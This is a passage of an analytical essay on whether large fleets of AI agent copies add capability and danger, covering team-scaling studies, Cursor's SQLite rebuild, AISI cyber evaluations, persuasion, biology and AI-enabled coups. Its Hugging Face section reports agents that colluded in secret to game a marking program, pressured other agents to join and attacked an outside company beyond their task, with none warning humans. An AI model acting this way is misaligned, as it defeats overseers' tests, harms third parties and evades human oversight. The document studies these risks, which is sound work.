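Several research groups have compared real agents with these formulas. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked teams of one to five identical agents to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse simulated data and draw an image in code. Each of these programming jobs had twenty subtasks and came in three versions. In the most divisible version, eighteen subtasks were independent of each other. In the mixed version, ten were independent and ten formed a chain. In the least divisible version, sixteen depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents didn't have to negotiate over them, and timed each team.

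Amdahl's law limits five agents to a speed-up of 3.6 on the most divisible jobs, 1.7 on the mixed ones and 1.2 on the least divisible. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and the least divisible jobs gained almost nothing. On the most divisible jobs the typical speed-up was 2.19, significantly below the limit. Most of the shortfall came from teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limit, so at least one model lost little speed to coordination when someone else had divided the job sensibly. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks, the agents ran into conflicting edits, extra messages and delays caused by slow members.

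A team might also succeed at tasks where one agent fails. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four types of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. In a decentralised team they talk to each other directly, and in a centralised team an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members talk to each other. The researchers tried 260 combinations of team, task and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web browsing, office work and software repair. Every system had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team's members had to split the budget that a single agent could use alone.

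The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. This is a relative gain, so a single agent's score of 30% would become about 54%. On web browsing, decentralised teams did best, with a gain of 9.2%. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* explains why. Each time an agent crafts an item, it changes the stock of materials that later steps depend on. A single agent remembers what is left, but a team has to keep all its members updated.

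Tomašev and colleagues illustrated the patchwork AGI hypothesis with four agents writing a financial report, but their example left open whether one agent with all the same tools would do as well. In the finance experiment by Kim and colleagues, the single agent had the same tools and budget as the team, and the team still did much better. So dividing up the work helped in itself, at least for this type of analysis.

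Teams generally did not help on tasks that a single agent already got right more than about 45% of the time. They also struggled on tasks that required many tools, because each agent had too little of the budget left to use them properly. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times, since the orchestrator caught some mistakes before combining the work. The Decoder reports that in an earlier version of the study, centralised teams completed less than a third as many tasks per token as single agents did, and hybrid teams about a fifth.

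The 45% threshold has become a rule of thumb, but it is a rough one. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picks the best type of team for 87% of the cases it was not fitted to. The threshold also applies to a single agent's success rate on a given task, not to a model's overall ability. A fleet would be most worrying if it could do something that no single agent could, and on such a task a single agent's success rate is close to zero, far below the threshold. The 45% rule therefore gives no reason to expect a team to fail at that task, though it doesn't show that the team would succeed.

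A Stanford study found even less benefit when compute budgets were equal. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the researchers gave two sets of multi-step reasoning problems to four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared a single agent with five types of team. The single agent almost always did best or tied for best. Information can get lost when one agent hands work to another, while a single agent keeps everything in one train of thought. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text of the problems, because several agents with less to read filtered out the noise better. Weaker models also gained more from teamwork than stronger ones.

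Comparisons at equal budgets are fair if we want to know how an engineer should spend a fixed sum. They are less informative about a large fleet, because an operator who runs a thousand agents is usually spending far more than an operator who runs one. A thousand agents could waste nine-tenths of their effort and still do a hundred times as much as one. We should compare the fleet with other uses of the same chips, such as letting one agent think for much longer, and with what an attacker or a defender could achieve before a deadline.

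### Where extra agents start to get in the way

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, increased the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web development projects, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. They used one model, Kimi K2, kept the instructions the same, and measured the average number of tokens each agent used. This average fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. They call eight the empirical optimum.

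But "optimum" is misleading here, because the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. To take an invented example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens on a project and eight agents used 60,000 each, the average would be 40% lower but the total would be almost five times as high. The average also doesn't measure how soon the team finished or how good the website was. The study does show that total token use began to grow faster than the team once it had more than about eight members, as we would expect if every agent was trying to keep track of every other agent.

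Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement that Brooks recommended, in which a surgeon-like coordinator directs specialists, most of whom do not talk to each other. The team produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens to other agent systems, but it took longer. Routing everything through one coordinator reduces the number of messages but makes people or agents wait their turn.

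Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found a different limit using a guessing game, described in *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža. Each agent sees only part of a national flag, and the group has to identify the country. Agents can pass their guesses to one listener, broadcast them to the others or send them to a manager that returns an opinion. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents have agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of rounds. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

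The best group size of sixteen is specific to the flag game, since the best number must depend on how much each agent sees and how many have to agree. Few companies wait for 85% of their staff to agree before they act. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports two other findings from the same research that probably apply more widely. Groups that mixed different models did better than groups running a single model, as we would expect if copies make the same mistakes, and clear instructions improved results more than extra agents did.

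The largest group of agents that anyone has tested was also the least organised. MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and react to each other without a common task. *Superminds Test* added agents that looked like ordinary members but posted carefully chosen problems. Some were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Others required agents to combine information that several members had posted, or just to continue a count. The paper used the criterion of collective intelligence given earlier, that a group has to do better than its best member could alone.

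MoltBook's answers to the hard questions were far worse than those of a single leading model, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant. Agents rarely combined information from different posts, mainly because most posts received no reply, even on the counting task. When agents did reply, they often combined the information correctly. This is strong evidence against a large enough crowd of agents organising itself, but weak evidence about an agent team. Agents on MoltBook had no reason to answer a stranger's question, whereas an operator can give every agent part of the job and require it to report back.

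### Paying for speed

Ord's September 2026 analysis, *Swarm scaling*, examines how much extra agents help when they work as a team. Understanding AI quotes it in *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. The analysis borrows a measure that economists use for human researchers, called the "stepping on toes" parameter and written as λ. In the usual formula, n workers on the same task make progress as fast as n^λ workers would if they never got in each other's way. Doubling the workers therefore halves the time if λ is 1 and makes no difference if λ is 0.

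A team of n agents therefore finishes n^λ times as fast as one agent, but does n^(1−λ) times as much work in total. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At 0.5, a hundred agents finish ten times as fast as one and do ten times as much work. At 0.7, they finish about 25 times as fast and do about four times as much work.

The next table compares these speed-ups with Amdahl's law.

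| Agents | Amdahl, p = 0.9 | Amdahl, p = 0.99 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 | 100 | 631 |

The two approaches agree reasonably well for small teams but diverge for larger ones, because Amdahl's law limits the total speedup and the economists' formula does not. Any particular job must have such a limit, since some steps have to follow others. A constant λ makes more sense for an open-ended programme of research, where there is always something else to try, than for a project with a fixed list of parts. We should be wary of applying Ord's estimate to teams much larger than the ones it came from.

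Ord says that 0.5 to 0.7 is about what economists find for human teams. If he is right, AI copies do not yet work together noticeably better than people do, despite the advantages Patel expects from identical minds and instant copying. They don't work together much worse either, which counts against the view that using many agents adds almost nothing.

The most famous example of a large team is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at the same time during a run of 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. If we apply Ord's range, a single agent would have needed between one and six years, because it would have avoided most of the duplication. A thousand agents would have needed between 12 and 18 days, and would have used a third to a half as much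 labour as the 10,000 did. (OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.)

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of its work on teams of agents, said he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 of them. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, Understanding AI reports, but the company hadn't checked because such runs are so expensive. He attributed less than a tenth of the success to the team of agents and the rest to the underlying model's ability. This is some evidence for the view that AI won't become dangerous until individual models improve, though we can't verify his estimate. A team's speed may still matter a great deal to anyone who needs an answer quickly.

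Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares team sizes more directly. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and adding more helped much less. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty when every team had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, claims a smaller benefit. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its statement that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. If both figures came from the same run, λ would be only about 0.33, and by Amdahl's law the agents would have split about 79% of the work.

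These results concern speed. Testing whether a group can solve harder problems, however long it takes, requires a different measure, and there the evidence is less favourable to groups. Naam argues that scores on hard problems rise at best logarithmically with the number of agents, meaning that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, and often more slowly than that. Even a power law can mean slow growth. If results grow as n to the power 0.5, doubling them takes four times as many agents, but at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With gains that slow, q*(n), defined earlier as the ability each copy needs for n copies to cause some harm together, would fall very slowly as n grows. Naam grants that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he wrote mainly about whether AI could improve itself.

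However, on 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, published a comparison in which teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. A team completed one task that the single agent never finished. Understanding AI notes that teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and that it isn't clear how far the result generalises. One task is weak evidence, but it is the kind we would need to show that groups can do things a single agent couldn't do with more time.

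One explanation is that a single agent has limited memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* considers a job with five independent subtasks. If one agent does them in order, it carries a record of the first four into the fifth and has to consult that record for every token it writes. Five agents with one subtask each would read about a fifth as much in total. Once a job is too long for the agent's context window, the agent also has to replace its earlier work with a summary, which may leave out something it needs.

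In a forum comment, Ord accepts that this could make a team competitive with one agent that thinks for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens, and he guesses that further thinking helps less beyond that point. But ten agents that each think for 900,000 tokens can't read all of each other's thoughts either. They have to exchange summaries, which may not be much better than one agent reading a summary of its own earlier work. The team would mainly have an advantage on jobs where an agent doesn't need to know most of what the others are doing.

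Most of the experiments with small teams used models that had learned to work alone. Brown has said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models seemed to get distracted when other agents messaged them. The company now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents divided themselves into teams without anyone telling them to, which the agents on MoltBook never managed. Results from 2025 may therefore underestimate what a current model can do in a group, and Ord's λ could rise.

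### Rebuilding a database

The controlled experiments involve fairly short tasks, but in early 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had a large team of agents build a web browser from scratch. In Cursor's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept but says that it fell far short of polished software. One agent had the job of combining the others' work, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

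Cursor then redesigned the team and, in July, compared the old and new versions on another project, rebuilding the widely used database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page SQLite manual, but no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents broke the project into parts, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor graded the results using a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, which the agents had not heard about. The old and new teams ran the same models for the same length of time.

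The difference was largest with Grok 4.5, so the first three rows below come from that model. A merge conflict occurs when agents make incompatible changes to the same file.

| | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |
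| Test score at the four-hour limit, across all models | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Lines of code in the engine, with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The old team saved 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new team. But it produced roughly one conflict for every change, and it wrote three separate packages to handle the same database language because planners did not know about each other's work. In one file, 1,173 agents made conflicting changes. This is close to the extreme case of Brooks's law above, in which everyone has to keep up with everyone else.

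Cursor fixed this by reorganising the agents, without changing the models. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. They recorded these decisions in shared documents that the code linked to. When two workers made incompatible changes, a neutral agent combined them, because the workers tended either to overwrite the other's change or to abandon their own. If a file became so large that everyone needed to edit it, a worker could flag it, and another agent would split it up while the rest waited. Agents also recorded anything unexpected in a short guide for their successors.

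One reviewer might see everything a worker had done, while another saw only the finished code. Some ran on different models. Lin found that no reviewer caught everything, but several dissimilar ones together caught much more. A team might use such a mix to reduce the correlated errors that copies make.

This affects when danger could arrive, because a fleet can become more capable without any improvement in its members. Three months after testers declare a model safe, somebody might find a better way to organise copies of it. However, good models can also compensate for poor organisation. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old team eventually passed every test too, although it wrote more than six times as much code.

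The project also suggests that most members of a large team can be fairly ordinary. The new team did about equally well with every combination of models, but the cost ranged from $10,565, when GPT-5.5 did everything, to $1,339, when Opus 4.8 made the plans and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. The workers accounted for only $411 of the lower figure. Lin argues that a large project needs the best available model at only a few moments, and that once a good planner has written detailed instructions, weaker models only have to follow them. If the same is true of harmful projects, an operator might need a few excellent copies and many adequate ones. Planning would be the scarce ability, and a model that couldn't plan the project would not gain that ability from having more workers.

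Cursor's evidence has serious limitations. The company was testing its own product, and its finding that cheap workers are good enough favours its own model, as the outside commentary *Cursor Agent Swarms* points out. The commentary adds that most projects lack tests as thorough as SQLite's. Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. It inspected the code for shortcuts but did not analyse it deeply. The models couldn't look up SQLite's code during the experiment, but they may have learned a good deal about it in training, since it is public.

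Cursor compared one team with another, and Lin gives no result for one agent doing the whole job alone. The experiment therefore shows that a well-organised team does far better than a badly organised one, but not that either could do something a single agent couldn't. Lin suspects that a team helps mainly by giving each agent less to keep in mind, and that working in parallel matters less.

Cursor's engineers had to find and repair each way the agents went wrong, but it now seems likely that fleets can improve faster than people learn to manage them. The management scholar Ethan Mollick used to think that getting agents to work as a group would require careful design, like building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing in October 2026, he writes that he was wrong and that AI can also learn to organise work. His evidence is mostly his own experience with recent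 products. If he is right, an attacker without Cursor's expertise could still run an effective team.

Even a very good team of this kind has done only part of what a software company does. Since 2000, SQLite's developers have had to decide which features to add, keep old databases working, respond to users and find faults that appear only on unusual machines or after a power cut. Cursor's tests checked only whether the program gave correct answers to queries. The agents also began with 835 pages describing exactly what to build, which SQLite's human developers had taken more than two decades to work out. The Navier–Stokes run was intellectually far more demanding, but it lasted less than four days and had a single, clearly stated goal. The browser, which had no comparable test, remained unfinished.

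## Which dangerous capabilities gain most from numbers and speed?

Cursor's agents could rebuild a database program because the job divided into parts and a test showed whether each part worked. Harmful projects differ in how well they meet these conditions. A criminal group that wants to break into ten thousand companies can assign each company to a different copy of an AI system, but a group that wants to grow a pathogen has to wait for its cultures, however many copies it runs.

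### What holds a project back

Suppose a project contains W hours of work that copies can divide between them, D hours of work that has to happen in sequence, and M hours of waiting for people, materials or equipment. If n copies each work k times as fast as a person, the project takes

W/(nk) + D/k + M

hours. Extra copies shorten only the first term, while faster copies shorten the first two. Nothing the operator does with its chips affects M.

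Two projects with invented figures show how much the gain can vary. The first is a search of thousands of networks for weaknesses, with W = 100,000, D = 20 and M = 0. One person would need about fifty working years, but a thousand copies at ten times human speed would need 12 hours. The second is a laboratory project with W = 5,000, D = 1,000 and M = 4,000. The same thousand copies would cut the time from one person's 10,000 hours to about 4,100, a speedup of less than two and a half times.

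The formula assumes that the copies can do every step, including any that needs a rare insight. On this basis, the main dangers sort roughly as follows.

| Danger | Main limit | What more copies add | What faster copies add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Divisible search, then a chain of steps inside each network | More targets and more attempts | Less time for defenders to react |
| Mass persuasion | People's attention | More conversations at once | Almost nothing |
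| Biological weapons | Laboratory work, materials and practical skill | Some help with planning | Little |
| Weapons based on undiscovered science | Rare insight | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seizing power | The cooperation of many people, and physical force | Replacements for some of those people | Less time for opponents to organise |

Copies that did AI research could produce better models, which might eventually change every row. The strength of the evidence varies widely between rows. Researchers have measured cyber attacks in detail, while the case for AI-assisted coups rests almost entirely on argument.

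### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has AI agents attack them. An attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, or 14, according to an AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

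Agents got further when AISI let them use more tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Opus 4.6, completed 22 with 100 million. Switching to Mythos Preview therefore added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens, although the later steps may be harder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, focused on industrial equipment, which no model had managed before.

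On a wider set of hacking tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, this model would need 2.4 billion tokens, 48 times as many, to reach 60%. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the cost rose in proportion, runs with 2.4 billion tokens would cost about $500 on average and always less than $3,000.

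AISI has also found that the computing power an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. This fits the idea that many attacks require a large amount of competent work more than exceptional insight.

However, these budgets all went to one agent that worked for longer, so we can't tell from them what a thousand agents would do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten short, independent runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On difficult exam questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On two sets of programming tasks and one of advanced mathematics, it added only about three to six percentage points. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on the mathematics problems,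 of which there were only twelve, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

McFadyen and colleagues didn't run this comparison on hacking tasks. An intrusion probably resembles the programming tasks more than the exam questions, since each step builds on what the agent has already done to the system. If so, many agents that each work briefly would be a poor substitute for one that keeps going. But an operator with a large fleet can let every copy work for a long time.

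Repeated attempts help most when a model succeeds only sometimes. If Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones three times in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Ten copies would then be almost as good as a much more reliable model. An attacker could also easily recognise the successful attempt.

AISI's hardest network shows the limits of this reasoning. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

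This looks like a threshold in individual ability, which supports the view that the danger will come only with better models. But a few failures can't distinguish a model that will never succeed from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In the second case, 5,000 independent attempts would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If every copy fails for the same reason, 5,000 attempts are no better than one. We can't tell from AISI's results which description fits GPT-5.6 Sol.

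The case for counting copies is strongest when each copy can carry out an attack alone, because their number then determines how many victims there are. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs, and an operator with enough chips could start them all on the same afternoon. A hundred human teams that each took a week per network would need more than a year to attack as many networks.

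The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI's simulation had no human defence team, and that AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. The lack of defenders makes AISI's networks easier to attack than real ones in an important respect. A security team that investigated an alarm within an hour might stop an intrusion that takes five. Faster copies would leave defenders less time, but thousands of simultaneous attacks might also create a pattern that they could spot.

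Defenders can use the same models. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), says defenders have to spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers spend exploiting them. Defenders have some advantages, since a company can search its own software before releasing it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it, though installation is often the slow part. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to disregard risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. This defensive work falls largely under M in the formula above.

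If both sides have large fleets, individual ability may again decide the outcome. Genewein and colleagues suggest that only the most advanced models may be good enough for cyber defence, because attackers and defenders keep trying to outdo each other. AISI also reports that the two Astra models did original, experimental security research by themselves, which it had not seen before. Cheap copies of a weaker model might be able to exploit familiar mistakes but not do this kind of research.

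Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests but didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe when it was released. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions. But public models have safeguards, and a capability can exist for some time before anyone with the intent and money uses it. By December 2026, attackers had used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though we can't tell from these attacks how much of the work AI did. Some of the British department's online services were down for days.

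### What the Hugging Face agents did together

The best evidence on large-scale cooperation comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

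Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the incident to tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for a way to make the automatic marking program pass them anyway. More than 50 agents joined the discussion within a few hours of the first message, and the group eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to learn how the marking worked.

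The number of agents that cheated together was new, but cheating itself was not unusual. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

The group could do at least one thing that no agent could do alone: learn how the marking program treated an agent's submitted answer. An agent stops running once it submits, so it can never observe this itself. Some agents therefore arranged for others to receive information about the marking after they had stopped. Thinking for longer or working faster would not have let a single agent learn this.

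Some agents also took risks for the group, agreeing to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Long-running agents recruited participants, looking for agents with little of their budget left or little chance of passing, and sometimes pressed them to take part. But the agent that first proposed gathering information about the marking removed its own version of the experiment minutes before it submitted, having decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others might learn.

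Nobody assigned the agents work, so they organised themselves. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, started the main message board and passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Investigators picked the records of 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Agents introduced rules for asking others to wait, vetoing a plan and naming an owner for shared equipment. They began to use digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

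This organisation was often clumsy. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none, and went ahead. Others overwrote or duplicated each other's work. Two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently independently, and the first mailbox never received a message. Human offices and Cursor's early teams have had similar problems, but here the agents fixed some of them without human help.

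Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have reached. They add that it is hard to be sure without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. The group never found the general way to fool the marking program that it was looking for.

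It may not have needed one. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the marking program would also inspect the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included this check, so hundreds of agents spent most of four days on a problem that didn't exist.

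It is less clear how much the group contributed to the attack itself. One agent found the first opening, another confirmed it, and hundreds joined within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time soon took part. The large number of attempts surely made progress faster and a lucky discovery more likely, but one agent might have succeeded with enough time. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. By then the attack had also produced little that helped with the marking.

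The AI models involved were also not a random sample. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most came from an internal research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators call this model highly persistent, and a different model might have given up on the impossible tasks.

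Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one declined. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer with no named author, METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human, although three considered it. Most of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so this is much weaker evidence of a low warning rate than 1,200 independent decisions would be. If the decisions had been independent and each agent had a one-in-400 chance of trying to warn a human, the chance that none did would be about 5%.

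In the simulated mathematics conference that Paglieri and colleagues studied, by contrast, several agents objected to the cheating and tried to alert the organisers. This may be because the conference had organisers to complain to, whereas the Hugging Face agents mostly dealt with other agents that wanted to cheat. The models' training may also have mattered. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is typical, so a fleet's operator should not count on one of its agents to raise the alarm.

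The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The incident came nowhere close to mass harm, but it shows that copies can cooperate in large numbers without being told to, and without sharing any ambition beyond passing a test. Such cooperation is still far from the secret plan in Karnofsky's scenario.

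### Talking to millions of people

Persuasion is even easier than hacking to split among many copies of an AI, because copies that talk to different people don't need to coordinate. Running each copy faster adds almost nothing, since people read only about five tokens a second.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. A single copy already outperforms the experts on these measures, so mass persuasion is a poor example of ordinary copies making up for a lack of individual talent. Running more copies mainly increases the size of the audience.

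If a campaign wanted a ten-minute conversation with each of ten million people, 10,000 human canvassers working eight hours a day would need about three weeks. AI copies could hold all the conversations at once by generating around 53 million tokens a second, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's output in 2025. They might not need to be copies of the best model. In an earlier study of 19 models, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and instructions aimed at persuasion mattered more than model size. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

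Getting people's attention is much harder than generating text. Participants in an experiment are already in the conversation, but a real campaign has to find people who will listen, often while its opponents run copies of their own. A hundredth message to the same person probably adds much less than the first. People can also give to charity without changing their lives, whereas a campaign for mass violence would have to persuade them to do something dangerous, and many would report the attempt.

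### Work at the laboratory bench

Biology is the clearest case in which the physical world could limit an advantage in numbers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to work with or without language models, and everyone could use the internet. The main outcome was whether they completed a set of laboratory tasks that together represented a demanding biological procedure. Of those with AI help, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

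These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't show that AI made people do worse. It could also easily have missed a real benefit, because even a doubling of the success rate, from about five successes to ten, often can't be distinguished from chance in a trial this small. People with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

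The trial tested whether a novice could use advice, not what a fleet could do by itself. A thousand copies could read the scientific literature, compare plans and analyse results much faster than one adviser. But they couldn't improve the novice's manual skill or make cells grow faster, and a second copy of the same model would often repeat the first one's advice. Running many experiments in parallel would also require more benches, materials and people, which cost money and are easier to notice than extra computation.

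The trial and this argument are only partly reassuring. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may give better practical advice. A trained team that already has a laboratory faces different obstacles from a novice, and might gain more from faster planning and analysis. Automated laboratories could also reduce human work. But experiments would still involve waiting, and judging whether they had worked can require experience that nobody has written down. If biological danger increases, better individual models and better equipment will probably contribute more than larger numbers of copies.

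### Replacing the people a coup needs

Someone who wants to seize a country needs help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run ministries, and engineers have to keep communications working. Any of them may refuse, resign or warn the public. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace uncooperative people with AI workers.

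They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive might openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law or the institution. Somebody might secretly train such a loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a small group might gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons. The third route may require abilities beyond those of the best humans, but the first two depend largely on having enough competent, obedient workers.

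Surveillance shows how much labour AI could save. Suppose a government wanted to read 10,000 words of messages a day from each of 50 million people. At normal reading speed, it would need more than four million full-time readers, many of whom might sympathise with the people they were watching. The same text comes to about 670 billion tokens a day, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI generated in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and it costs less for a model to read text than to write it. Copies of a model could also split the work almost perfectly.

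Besides handling paperwork, a regime has to guard buildings, arrest opponents and control crowds, and AI copies in a data centre can't do these physical jobs. Until robots can replace soldiers and police officers, a coup would need many armed people, who might be less willing to act if they saw the civil service dismissed. Other institutions could use their own AI systems to expose or resist the plot. A fast AI fleet might let the plotters act before their opponents had organised, but speed would matter less in a long occupation than in the first few days.

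No experiments have tested this argument, and most of it is about how people would behave, but it requires only that AI systems obey somebody. The similarity of copies also matters politically, because thousands of human officials each decide whether to carry out an unlawful order, whereas copies of one model may all decide the same way. A model that reliably refused such orders could deprive a coup of its AI workforce, while one that reliably obeyed would remove a check that has depended on many people's consciences.

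## Could a large workforce of AI researchers bring the danger forward?

A large workforce of AI researchers could bring the danger forward indirectly, even if groups of ordinary copies are never dangerous themselves. An AI developer with thousands of copies of a competent model can put them to work on its next model. The copies need to be useful at AI research, but they don't need to know anything about pathogens or power grids. The model they help to build may then have a dangerous capability, perhaps even in a single copy.

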